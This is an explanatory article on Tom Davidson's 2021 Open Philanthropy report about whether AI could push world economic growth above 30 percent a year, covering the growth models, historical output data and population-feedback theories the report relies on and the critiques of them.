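# Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth? Open Philanthropy's 2021 Report and the Economists Who Disputed It

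## The question the report asked and the economics it uses

Explosive growth is growth of more than 30 percent a year in gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. Since 1900 the world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Tom Davidson (2021) asked whether AI could raise that rate tenfold before 2100. He concluded that this is "plausible but far from certain" and put the probability at roughly 30 percent. Davidson was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization since renamed Coefficient Giving. His degree is in physics and philosophy, according to Lawfare's *Tom Davidson*. Open Philanthropy published the report in June 2021 and sought reviews, several of them from academic economists.

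The question came out of work by Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra, who had been estimating when "transformative AI" would arrive. As Cotra explained to Daniel Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, the term means software that affects the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. To make this measurable, Cotra required that growth become ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. In Davidson's wording, transformative AI drives GWP growth of about 20 to 30 percent a year. Cotra left open how the software works to avoid disputes over whether it would be a single program or have feelings, and accepted that this made the definition somewhat less concrete.

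Open Philanthropy cared about the date because it had to decide how much to spend on risks from AI and how much on other causes. Cotra, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, asked for comments on the forecast and warned that the numbers were still in flux, but they were high: about 50 percent by 2050 and about 80 percent by 2100. Davidson thought these were large probabilities to attach to an extraordinary claim, and looked for a strong reason to reject them. Economics could in principle supply one, since Cotra had defined the technology by its effect on growth. Good grounds for expecting 3 percent growth until 2100 would rule out explosive growth, and transformative AI along with it. Davidson found no such grounds. (The inference runs in one direction only. Machines as able as people could exist and still not be transformative in Cotra's sense, if something else held the economy back.)

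Davidson offered three arguments for taking explosive growth seriously. First, for most of history more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas, and AI that does the work of people could restore that loop. Second, standard models of twentieth-century growth often produce explosive growth if capital (machines, buildings and the like) can replace labor. Third, even someone who trusts neither kind of model cannot confidently rule out another rise in growth, because growth has risen greatly over the past ten thousand years for reasons nobody understands well. Davidson also thought it quite plausible that growth will slow over the century.

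### What 30 percent a year means

An economy growing at an annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about 23 years at 3 percent and 2.6 years at 30 percent. After ten years, the economy is a third larger at 3 percent growth and almost fourteen times as large at 30 percent.

GWP is the number of people multiplied by their average income, so it can double if the population doubles, if average income doubles, or through a mixture of the two. Higher income includes better goods as well as more of them, so a growth rate also roughly measures how fast people invent new technology and put it to use. Davidson's companion post for general readers, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), gives examples of what ten times the pace would mean. Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to electrify their factories and homes, which would have taken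 seven years at that pace. The first commercial mobile phone went on sale in 1983 at about $10,000, and by 2021 some 3.5 billion people used smartphones. That change would have taken four years. Some fields, such as fundamental physics, might advance no faster than now, provided that other sectors made up the difference. Davidson did not assume that any of this would be good for people or for the planet.

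In a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) consider how AI might affect the economy by 2030. In their "extreme" scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work and gross domestic product (GDP) grows by 15 percent a year. That is fast enough to double GDP every five years, but still only half of Davidson's threshold.

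### Capital and diminishing returns

Economists describe an economy by a production function, a formula that gives output from the amounts of the inputs. The most familiar is the Cobb–Douglas function:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Y stands for output, K for capital, L for labor and A for the level of technology. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1. If each unit of capital and labor earns what the last unit adds to output, α is the capital share, the fraction of income that goes to the owners of capital. This share has been around 0.3 for most of the past fifty years. Economists can't observe A directly, so they calculate it as the part of output that the amounts of capital and labor don't explain, and call it total factor productivity (TFP).

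If α = 0.3 and 100 workers with 100 machines produce 100 units of output, doubling both workers and machines raises output to 200, but doubling the machines alone raises it only to 123. A third hundred machines adds 16 more units, and a fourth adds between 12 and 13. Once the same 100 workers have 1,000 machines, another hundred adds less than 6. Davidson illustrates these diminishing returns to capital with laptops. The first billion, given to the workers who would gain most, raise world output noticeably, but after ten billion, the next billion add almost nothing to output because there are not enough people to use them.

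New capital comes from investment. In the usual equation, capital changes each year by sY − δK, where s is the fraction of output that people invest and δ is the fraction of the capital stock that wears out. Suppose s is 20 percent and δ is 5 percent. In the first year, the economy above builds 20 machines and loses 5, so it grows. But as machines are added, losses rise in proportion to the number of machines, while output rises more slowly. Growth stops at about 725 machines and 181 units of output, where investment only replaces the machines that wear out. If people invested a larger fraction of output, the economy would still stop growing, but at a higher level of output.

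Better technology can keep the economy growing. If A rises by 1.4 percent a year, output per worker eventually rises by 1.4/(1 − 0.3), or 2 percent a year, because capital grows along with output and contributes the rest. Output per person has grown about 2 percent a year since 1900 in the richest and most technologically advanced countries. Economists call these countries the frontier and usually use the United States to represent them.

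Growth theorists call an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it, as with machines but not land. Labor is accumulable if a richer society has more workers as a result, and much of Davidson's argument depends on whether it does. The shape of growth depends on how strongly output increases accumulable inputs and how strongly those inputs increase output in turn. In a simple economy with Y = K^β, no wear and a share s of output invested, capital grows at the rate sK^(β−1), so its growth slows, stays constant or speeds up depending on whether β is below, at or above 1. The following table shows each case with an initial growth rate of 10 percent.

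| Exponent β | Growth of capital at the start | After capital has doubled once | After it has doubled five times | Name for the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% | 6.2% | 0.9% | Sub-exponential |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | Exponential |
| 1.3 | 10% | 12.3% | 28% | Super-exponential |

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, whether fast or slow. Super-exponential growth is growth at a rising percentage rate, and it can be very slow for a long time. If the exponents on the accumulable inputs in a Cobb–Douglas function add up to more than 1, those inputs have increasing returns, meaning that doubling all of them more than doubles output.

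### Why ideas give increasing returns

Increasing returns are not obviously possible, since adding a second factory identical to the first, with an identical workforce, should only double production. In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Paul Romer (1990) accepted this for factories and workers but argued that technology is a different sort of input.

Romer treats technology as a set of instructions for combining raw materials. A century ago, people could make pictures with iron oxide only by using it as a pigment; later, they put it on plastic tape and recorded video. Instructions are nonrival, meaning one person's use of them does not limit anyone else's. Machines and skills are rival. A person who knows how to add can only be in one place at a time, and training a second person costs as much as training the first, whereas a design is expensive to create but costs almost nothing to copy.

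Romer's example is a maker of computer disk drives. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, then builds a factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it does not need to redesign the drive. Now suppose it had instead spent 20,000 hours designing a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory and workers could make. If the firm doubles every input, including design time, it produces 200,000 of the larger drives a year, with three times the original total storage capacity.

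In the Cobb–Douglas function above, doubling K and L doubles Y, and doubling A as well quadruples it. Romer's reasoning does not depend on that formula. If F(A, X) is the output from technology A and a complete list X of rival inputs, then copying the factory doubles output, so F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X). If better technology raises output at all, F(2A, 2X) must be larger still.

Charles Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, explains how this affects living standards. (Jones is an economist at Stanford University, not the Benjamin Jones who reviewed Davidson's report.) One more computer makes one worker more productive, while the code for the first spreadsheet could do the same for any number of workers. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per head, and more researchers can make everybody richer. But if every worker and machine earned the full value of what it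 added at the margin, those payments would use up all of output and leave nothing for whoever had the idea. In Romer's model, inventors recover their costs by selling new goods for more than they cost to make.

### Where new technology comes from

An input is exogenous if the modeler sets its path from outside, and endogenous if the model explains how it changes. Economists apply the same two words to whole theories. In Robert Solow's 1956 exogenous growth model, capital is endogenous, but technology improves at a rate set from outside the model, and long-run growth of income per person follows that rate. Economists use endogenous growth theory to try to explain the rate. Romer (1994), in *The Origins of Endogenous Growth*, describes growth in such theories as an outcome of the economic system, as opposed to "forces that impinge from outside". In some endogenous models, growth comes from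 machines or education. Davidson relies mostly on idea-based models, in which growth comes from research that produces shareable ideas.

These models need an equation for research. The one that Davidson uses says that the yearly addition to technology equals A^φ X, where X is research effort, for instance the number of scientists. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = A^(φ−1) X

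The research-returns parameter φ describes how existing technology affects the discovery of new technology. Earlier discoveries can help later ones, which raises φ, but people may have found the easy ideas first, which lowers it. If φ is exactly 1, a constant number of researchers produces a constant rate of growth. If φ is below 1, each further 1% gain in technology takes more research than the last. Each time the technology level A doubles, research effort must rise by a factor of 2^(1−φ) to keep growth constant. That factor is 1.4 for φ = 0.5, 2 for φ = 0, and 8 for φ = −2. If φ is above 1, growth accelerates even with a fixed number of researchers.

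When φ is between 0 and 1, past discoveries make research more productive in absolute terms, but not by enough to maintain the percentage growth rate.

When φ is below 1 and research effort grows at a steady rate n, the growth rate of technology settles at n/(1 − φ). With φ = −1 and a research workforce growing 4 percent a year, technology improves by 2 percent a year. If the workforce stops growing, technology still improves, but at a rate that falls toward zero. Models of this kind are called semi-endogenous. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* summarizes them in the rule that the long-run growth rate equals the degree of increasing returns multiplied by the growth rate of research effort.

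### How easily machines replace workers

The Cobb–Douglas function contains a hidden assumption about how far capital can stand in for labor. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of machines to workers when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of machines. Cobb–Douglas fixes σ at 1. A more general formula lets it vary:

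Y = A [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The next table starts from the earlier example, in which 100 workers produce 100 units with 100 machines. The number of machines increases, while the number of workers, the technology and α, at 0.3, stay the same.

| Number of machines | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 137 | 200 | 272 |
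| 10,000 | 142 | 398 | 1,369 |
| 100,000 | 143 | 794 | 10,377 |

When σ is 0.5, output never passes 143, however many machines there are, because machines are of little use without people to work with them. When σ is 1, output has no ceiling, but each tenfold increase in machines only doubles it, and the benefit of one more machine falls toward zero. When σ is above 1, the benefit of one more machine never falls below a certain floor, which is 0.09 units of output in the last column. Capital can then keep accumulating without additional workers, provided that technology is advanced enough and the rate of investment high enough for new machines to outnumber those that wear out.

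Davidson explains that when σ is above 1, some amount of capital, possibly a very large amount, can completely replace any worker. This is a weaker condition than perfect substitution, where σ is infinite and machines match people job for job.

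## What ten thousand years of growth data show

A growth model can produce slowing, steady or accelerating growth, depending on its exponents. Before choosing among models, Davidson looked at the growth record without assuming a theory and found two trends that lead to very different forecasts.

Income per person in the United States, a country at the economic frontier, has grown steadily by about 2 percent a year since 1870, with the Great Depression as the only large interruption. If this continues until 2100, gross world product will grow slightly faster than 2 percent a year, because population growth and catch-up by poorer countries add a little. Davidson calls forecasts of this kind the "standard story", in which he also includes forecasts that growth will slow markedly or rise to about 4 percent.

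The other trend is the acceleration of world output. GWP growth first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first of these tenfold increases took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the pattern continues, the next one, to 30 percent, will come within a few decades. Davidson calls this the "explosive growth story". On the data alone, he would put some weight on both stories, with more on the standard story for the near future, since its data are recent and better, and more on the explosive growth story over longer periods.

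### Roodman's model of world output

David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, compiled the estimates of world output for *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). He multiplied estimated population by estimated income per person. For 10,000 BCE, he assumed 4 million people living on $400 a year in 1990 prices, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for subsistence income. That gives a GWP of $1.6 billion, compared with $73.6 trillion in 2019.

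Roodman then fitted an equation to the series:

growth rate of Y = sY^B + δ

Y is GWP, s reflects how much people invest and how productive the investment is, and δ is a very small allowance for depreciation. The growth rate is constant if the exponent B is 0 and rises over time if B is above 0, so B plays the same part as β − 1 in the simple economy of the previous section. Roodman's estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of GWP therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46.

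Under this pattern, if one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes 14 and the one after that 9. The times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into the roughly 43 years after the first, and output becomes infinite on a definite date. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues pointed this out in 1960, when they fitted a curve of the same kind to world population. As Roodman recounts in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), they forecast an infinite population for Friday, November 13, 2026, evidently as a joke. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had fallen by half when Roodman wrote.

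Roodman hoped to soften the paradox by adding chance. In his full model, random shocks affect growth at every moment and have lasting effects, so an epidemic might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. He simulated 10,000 alternative histories from 10,000 BCE onward. Actual GWP stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths, which is a close fit for a model with four parameters. But even with chance included, the probability that output never becomes infinite, starting from GWP in 2019, is only about 1 in 10^69, and the median date for infinite output is 2047. Davidson used the same model to find the first year of growth above 30 percent, and got a median of 2043 with an 80 percent range from 2034 to 2065.

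Nobody involved thinks that output can become infinite. Davidson compares the model to Newtonian mechanics, which works at low speeds but fails near the speed of light. A growth model could likewise hold for a long time before physical limits make it useless. Roodman took the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. That instability could also lead to decline. In one simulation where production used up natural resources, output soared and then fell to zero.

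### Where the model fails

Roodman tested the model by fitting it to the data before a given date, simulating the next stretch of history and checking where actual GWP fell among the simulated paths. If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly, with no relation between one date and the next. Instead, the model underestimated growth during the industrial revolution and overestimated recent growth. Actual GWP was above the 90th percentile in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and between the 20th and 30th percentiles in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019.

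One problem is that the model treats each shock as unrelated to the one before. It treats the slow growth since about 1970 as a series of unrelated negative shocks, so its forecasts return immediately to the rate implied by the long-run curve. Its median forecast for growth in 2020 was 7.1 percent, more than twice the usual rate. As a result, the model predicts explosive growth too early. Its range of dates is also too narrow, because it greatly underestimates the chance of several periods of unusually slow growth in a row.

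The forecast has also moved later as new data came in. The median date for infinite output was 2031 when Roodman stopped the series in 2000, but 2047 when he included data up to 2019.

Davidson compared the recent slowdown with earlier ones, counting any period in which growth did not rise as a slowdown. From 200 BCE to 1000 CE, growth was slower than in the previous thousand years, and the economy grew by a factor of only 1.7. From 1200 to 1400 it did not grow. Growth accelerated again after both periods. The slowdown since 1970 is shorter, but the economy has grown by a factor of 5.4 during it, and the model implies that growth should have risen a great deal over such an expansion. The mismatch with the model is two to three times as large at the frontier, where growth has not accelerated for about 120 years while output has grown ten- to fifteenfold. When Roodman fitted the model to French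 income per person, every observation after 1870 was below the median forecast. Davidson regards the GWP data as only a moderate reason to distrust the model, and the frontier data as a stronger one.

The model does even worse outside the period for which Roodman designed it. When it is fitted to estimates that go back a million years, it gives humanity a 98 percent chance of never taking off. Roodman and Davidson both reply that ideas could not spread quickly before people had language, so we should not expect the same equation to cover both eras. This is reasonable, but if they are right, the rules of growth have changed at least once.

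### The growth multiplier model

Davidson built a second model that starts from the world's actual growth rate. It keeps one feature of Roodman's equation, the rule that each time GWP grows by a given factor, the growth rate is multiplied by some number. The steps below use doublings of GWP.

1. Divide history into periods in which GWP doubled. The last two run from 1977 to 2000 and from 2000 to 2019.
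2. Calculate the average growth rate in each period.
3. Divide each rate by the rate in the period before. Davidson calls the result a growth multiplier. Growth in 2000–2019 was 1.19 times as fast as in 1977–2000, so that multiplier is 1.19.
4. Draw one multiplier at random from the list and apply it to the latest growth rate. If the latest rate is 4 percent and the draw is 1.25, the next rate is 5 percent.
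5. Calculate how long GWP takes to double at the new rate, which is 14 years at 5 percent. Add the drawn multiplier to the list and start again from step 4.

The model adds each draw to the list, so a simulated future with several slow periods becomes more likely to stay slow. Davidson's preferred version uses periods in which GWP grows by a factor of 1.6 rather than 2. The model can also make older multipliers less likely to be drawn. With Davidson's preferred discount, an observation from 1940 has 73 percent of the weight of one from 2000, an observation from 1820 has 53 percent, and one from 3000 BCE has 23 percent.

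| Chance that explosive growth has begun | Roodman's model | Growth multiplier model | Growth multiplier model, old data discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2034 | 2035 | 2036 |
| 50% | 2043 | 2082 | 2093 |
| 90% | 2065 | 2870 | Never |

The correction moves the median by about forty years, and the discount moves it by roughly another ten. In the last column, about 15 percent of the simulated futures never reach 30 percent growth. The earliest dates barely change, because a few high draws in a row are enough to produce them.

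A simplified calculation shows where the median comes from. On average, the growth rate has risen by about 40 percent each time GWP has doubled. Suppose it starts at 3 percent and keeps rising this way. The first doubling takes 23 years, and the second, at 4.2 percent growth, takes 17. By the seventh, growth is 22.6 percent and doubling takes less than three and a half years. After those seven doublings, which take about 75 years in total, growth is 31.6 percent and the economy is 128 times as large as at the start.

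More than half of those 75 years pass during the first two doublings, so the date depends mostly on growth in the next few decades. It also depends heavily on the multiplier. If the growth rate rose by only 19 percent per doubling, as it did most recently, it would take fourteen doublings, or about 137 years, to pass 30 percent.

Davidson thinks this model overcorrects. It assumes that growth will depart from its current rate only as the economy gets larger, but some return to the long-run trend seems likely. If AI that can readily replace workers arrives, he would trust a forecast between his model's and Roodman's. Otherwise, he would trust the standard story. Someone who expects no such AI for three decades should add about thirty years to the forecast, which moves the median to around 2110.

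Davidson concedes that some of his choices look arbitrary when considered apart from Roodman's equation. He measures changes in growth as ratios, and measuring them in percentage points would put explosive growth much later. Benjamin Jones, one of the report's reviewers, objected to comparing ratios.

### How much depends on ancient data

Estimates of ancient output are very rough. Roodman took most of his population figures before 1900 from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because historians have copied and adjusted one another's figures. One database puts the uncertainty at 100 percent for 10,000 BCE, 75 percent for the year 1, 25 percent for 1700 and 5 percent for 1900.

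Income figures are scarcer still. Maddison's estimates cover the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and Roodman filled the gaps by assuming income rose and fell with population. As a result, income per person in his series falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the survivors of the Black Death in Europe became richer. Since most people before 1800 lived close to subsistence, the early part of the series mostly tracks population and is not an independent check on whether output accelerated too.

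Errors of this kind have little effect on the forecast. When Roodman raised all his figures by their estimated uncertainty, the median date for infinite output moved from 2047 to 2043, and when he lowered them, it moved to 2050. Removing old data has a larger effect. The next table shows the median year in which explosive growth begins when Davidson fits each model to a shorter series. He discounts old data in the growth multiplier model.

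| First year of data | Roodman's model | Growth multiplier model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 2043 | 2093 |
| 1 CE | 2051 | 2092 |
| 1000 | 2091 | 2082 |
| 1300 | 2098 | 2089 |
| 1600 | 2171 | 2117 |
| 1800 | 2213 | 2302 |

Explosive growth by 2100 remains the median forecast without the data before 1300, but not without the data before 1600. (Roodman's model fits the series that begin in 1300 or later poorly, so those dates could easily shift by decades.)

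The growth multiplier model changes little at first because it counts doublings rather than years. GWP has doubled about fifteen times since 5000 BCE, and between six and seven of those doublings came after 1820. The product of the multipliers is the total rise in the growth rate, so the average multiplier depends only on the first rate, the last rate and the number of doublings. A hundredfold rise over fourteen steps averages about 39 percent per step, whether the growth rate rose smoothly or in one jump.

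Davidson argues that the models would forecast explosive growth even if the old data were quite inaccurate, since growth was certainly far slower in the past than it is now. But the data would have to be much better to show that growth rose smoothly, which is the reason for believing that such models describe history at all. Davidson accepts that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600 CE.

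### One slow step, or several

If growth was constant for most of history, the industrial revolution may account for nearly all of the acceleration. The researcher Ben Garfinkel considered this possibility in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* (2020). According to Davidson, Garfinkel found very little evidence of smooth acceleration in the pre-industrial data and thought those data highly unreliable. He proposed that growth instead rose in one slow step between about 1500 and 1900. Because the step took centuries, this view fits the observed rise in growth throughout that period.

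Davidson fitted Roodman's equation separately to data from before and after the industrial revolution. With only the data up to 1600, B falls from 0.55 to 0.18, so a doubling of GWP raises the growth rate by 13 percent rather than 46, and the median date for explosive growth is 2951. With data from 1800 onward, B is 0.03. Growth therefore accelerates much less within either period than across both, as Garfinkel's view implies. However, the early estimate is fragile, since B rises to 0.50 if the series begins in 5000 BCE rather than 10,000 BCE.

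Some of the dispute was about which value of B to test. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which uses an older series by the economist Brad DeLong, describes growth rates as rising roughly in proportion to the size of the world economy, which corresponds to a B of 1. In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mainly tested and rejected this value, and that any B above 0 still gives accelerating growth and, eventually, infinite output. He is right about the mathematics, but this doesn't make the early data more reliable or rule out a single step up in growth. Holden Karnofsky, who had prompted Davidson's investigation, called the fit between the data and accelerating growth reasonable though ambiguous in *A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes.

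In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson had proposed that growth rose in several steps. He modeled output over two million years as a sum of parts that each grow exponentially, at different rates. A fast-growing part can have little effect on total growth for a long time if it starts small. If nearly all of an economy grows by 0.1 percent a year, while an activity a thousandth of its size grows by 3 percent, the small activity overtakes the rest after about 240 years. The growth rate of the whole economy climbs from 0.1 to 3 percent, with most of the rise taking about 150 years, and then levels off.

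In Hanson's account, farming began one such growth mode around 10,000 BCE and industry another around 1700. His preferred version implies that growth will rise to about 12 percent even without a new mode, because the industrial one has not yet fully taken over. He used the timing and size of past transitions to tentatively forecast another by 2100, after which GWP would double at least every two weeks, far beyond Davidson's threshold. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson suggested that machines at least as intelligent as people could cause such a change.

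Davidson doubts that anyone can find a pattern in so few transitions, but he also thinks that a history of steps gives no reason to rule out another. Garfinkel's view probably needs a second step for the start of farming, and someone who accepts two steps has to explain why there could not be a third.

### The ignorance story

Someone who distrusts all these accounts holds what Davidson calls the "ignorance story." On this view, nobody knows why growth rose so much over ten thousand years or why frontier growth has been steady for the last 150, so nobody can say whether growth will rise again or how long the steady period will last. The ignorance story therefore doesn't justify confidence that explosive growth will come or that it won't.

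Davidson argues that being unable to imagine what could make the world economy grow so fast does not prove that nothing could. People in 1600 could not have imagined the industrial processes that later raised growth. Economists have also now described possible mechanisms, most of which involve machines that replace workers. Davidson gives some weight to the ignorance story but more to a particular explanation, centered on population, of why growth sped up and then became steady.

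Davidson uses similar reasoning against the objection that 30 percent lies too far outside the observed range. No large economy has come close to it. Even China, which could copy technology from richer countries, grew by about 8 percent a year at its peak, by his figure. But an observer in 5000 BCE who relied on past experience would have wrongly ruled out growth of 0.3 percent, and one in 1750 would have wrongly ruled out 3 percent.

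These examples count against assigning explosive growth a negligible probability, but they do less to show that it could happen by 2100. Davidson concedes that a tenfold rise in the growth rate within 80 years would be faster than any in history, since even the rise from 0.3 to 3 percent took more than 150 years. He answers that each tenfold rise has taken less time than the one before. But that pattern consists of only two intervals, and almost all of the longer one falls in the period with the worst data.

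## Why growth accelerated and then became steady

Davidson attributes the long acceleration to a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people produced more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when people in the richest countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Economists call this fall in birth rates the demographic transition.

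### Population and technology

Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, described the loop with three equations. The first gives output:

Y = A p^α

Here A is technology and p is population. Land is also an input, but its amount never changes, so Kremer sets it to 1. With land fixed, doubling the population less than doubles output, so α is below 1. The exponent on land, 1 − α, is land's share of income, just as the exponent on capital was capital's share.

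The second equation comes from Thomas Malthus's idea that population grows whenever income per person is above a certain level, ȳ, and shrinks whenever it is below. Technology then determines how many people the land can support:

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

If α is two-thirds, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually adds 3 percent to the population and nothing to income per person.

The third equation describes invention. In the simplest version, each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Everyone can use each invention, so technology grows at the rate gp, where g is the inventiveness of one person. Population must then grow at the rate gp/(1 − α), so a population twice as large grows at twice the rate.

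This applies to everyone who can exchange inventions, not to single countries. Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), but it is rich because it can use inventions from everywhere. Kremer also rejects the older view that people invent when crowding forces them to. If crowding were the main cause, invention should have slowed as incomes rose, but invention and incomes rose together.

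Kremer's assumption that technology grows at the rate gp is strong, so he also uses a more general equation from Charles Jones, in which technology increases each year by g p^λ A^φ. The new exponent, λ, is below 1 if inventors duplicate one another's work and above 1 if a larger population makes each of them more productive. The research-returns parameter φ means the same as before. The condition for acceleration follows in three steps.

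1. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, g p^λ A^(φ−1).
2. Since population adjusts to technology, A is proportional to p^(1−α). Substituting this makes the growth rate proportional to p^(λ−(1−α)(1−φ)).
3. Population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology, so its growth rate depends on p in the same way.

Growth accelerates if the exponent in step 2 is positive, or in other words if

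α > 1 − λ/(1 − φ)

Davidson tests this condition with λ = 1 and φ = −2.1, a pessimistic estimate from twentieth-century research. The threshold for α is then 1 − 1/3.1, or about 0.68, so land's share must be below 0.32. Kremer considered one-third a generous estimate of land's share, since landlords in sharecropping contracts usually take less than half of the crop and even very poor economies include some work other than farming.

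Davidson rounds the threshold to two-thirds and considers the condition plausible. The condition is plausible, but the margin is thin. If land's share is exactly one-third, the exponent is −0.03 and growth does not accelerate. If it is one-fifth, the exponent is 0.38, and each doubling of the population raises the growth rate by about 30 percent.

### Evidence from world population

Kremer fitted a straight line to 37 estimates of population and its subsequent growth, beginning a million years ago. On average, annual population growth was 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people. The table below compares the line with some of his data.

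| Year | Population | Growth implied by the line | Estimated growth until the next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 CE | 170 million | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1300 | 360 million | 0.19% | −0.03% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.47% | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.85% | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 1.58% | 2.02% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 2.33% | 1.81% |

The Black Death explains the miss in 1300. Kremer explains the one in 1980 by rising incomes, which had begun to lower birth rates.

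The ancient figures are poor, but Kremer argues that random errors would hide the pattern, not create it. If historians underestimate the population at some date, growth after that date looks too fast, so low populations appear to go with high growth, the opposite of the pattern he found. He also found the pattern in three other sets of population estimates. But later series on world output add little independent support. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), for dates before 1500 Maddison drew heavily on the atlas by McEvedy and Jones, which is also Kremer's main source, and DeLong took his population figures from Kremer.

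Technology might also have accelerated for reasons unrelated to population. Kremer calculates that a model of this kind would match the record only if φ were about 4. Each doubling of technology would then multiply its growth rate by eight, which did not happen after the Second World War. It is possible that φ was 4 until recently and then fell below 1, but Kremer finds this less plausible than a model in which technological progress depends on the number of people.

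### Five isolated regions

Kremer's other test compares regions that were cut off from one another, so it does not depend on a series of ancient population estimates. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and separated the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If more people produce more inventions, the regions that began with more people should have advanced further by the time Columbus restored contact. No counts of the initial populations exist, so Kremer assumes they were proportional to land area.

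By 1500, the five regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas had farming, cities and the elaborate calendars of the Aztecs and the Maya. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even some mainland tools, such as boomerangs and stone tools with handles. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology had been unrelated to initial population, the chance of this order would have been 1 in 120, or 1 in 24 without Flinders Island.

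The ranking is good evidence that something about the larger regions favored invention long before the industrial revolution. But it covers only five regions, and larger regions also have more kinds of plants, animals and climates, so it cannot show that the number of inventors was the cause.

The model also fits the ranking of the regions better than the sizes of the differences between them. To produce the Old World's population density in 1500, growth has to respond to population about six times as strongly as in Kremer's fitted line. Even then, the model predicts only 0.06 people per square kilometer in the Americas, where the estimate is 0.36. Kremer attributes part of the gap to bad estimates for 10,000 BCE and to his treatment of sub-Saharan Africa as part of the Old World, although contact across the Sahara was very limited. The simple model also can't explain why the Tasmanians forgot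 how to make bone tools, because it assumes that technology never declines.

### Why birth rates end the acceleration

In the simple version of Kremer's model, population adjusts to technology at once, so income per person never rises. In reality, people can have only so many children. As technological progress accelerates, population growth eventually cannot keep up, and income per person rises. Kremer also observes that population growth increases with income in poor societies and decreases with it in rich ones. The loop therefore ends once it has made people rich enough to choose smaller families.

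In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001), Charles Jones models people who divide their time between producing goods, doing research and raising children. When they are very poor, higher income mainly lowers the death rate, so population growth rises. Later, wages become high enough that people prefer to work more and have fewer children, and population growth falls toward a minimum rate that Jones assumes. The number of researchers then grows at a constant rate, so technology does too.

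Besides population, Jones's model depends on improvements in institutions that promote innovation, such as property rights, which he also stresses. He represents them by the share of income that goes to researchers. Sudden increases in this share help the model match the jump in living standards around the industrial revolution. Roodman's model, which has no such increases, underestimates growth in the same period.

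Oded Galor and David Weil published a model in 2000 that gives education a larger role. When technology changes quickly, schooling becomes more valuable, so parents have fewer children and spend more time educating each one. Better-educated people invent more, so growth speeds up further at first. But as families shrink, population growth falls to zero, and the economy settles at a constant rate of growth. Growth above that rate leads parents to have fewer children, which slows invention, and growth below it has the opposite effect.

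Davidson doubts that this second adjustment will happen, because he trusts the United Nations forecast that fertility will keep falling through the century. He uses both models to explain how acceleration ended, but not to argue that growth will stay constant.

### Falling birth rates or harder research

Research might instead have become harder, which could have ended the acceleration without any change in birth rates. Jones found that φ = 0.5 gave the best fit to ten thousand years of data, while estimates for the twentieth century are around −2. Davidson argues that such a fall in φ would not have been enough to end the acceleration. The next table applies the equations above with λ = 1 and a land share of one-fifth.

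| How population behaves | φ = 0.5 | φ = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| It rises with output, as Malthus assumed | Each doubling of population raises the growth rate by 87% | Each doubling raises it by 32% |
| It grows by 1% a year, whatever happens to output | Technology growth settles at 2% a year | Technology growth settles at 0.33% a year |

As research gets harder, it slows growth in both rows, but growth accelerates only in the first. The pattern depends on whether population responds to output, or in Davidson's terms, whether labor is accumulable.

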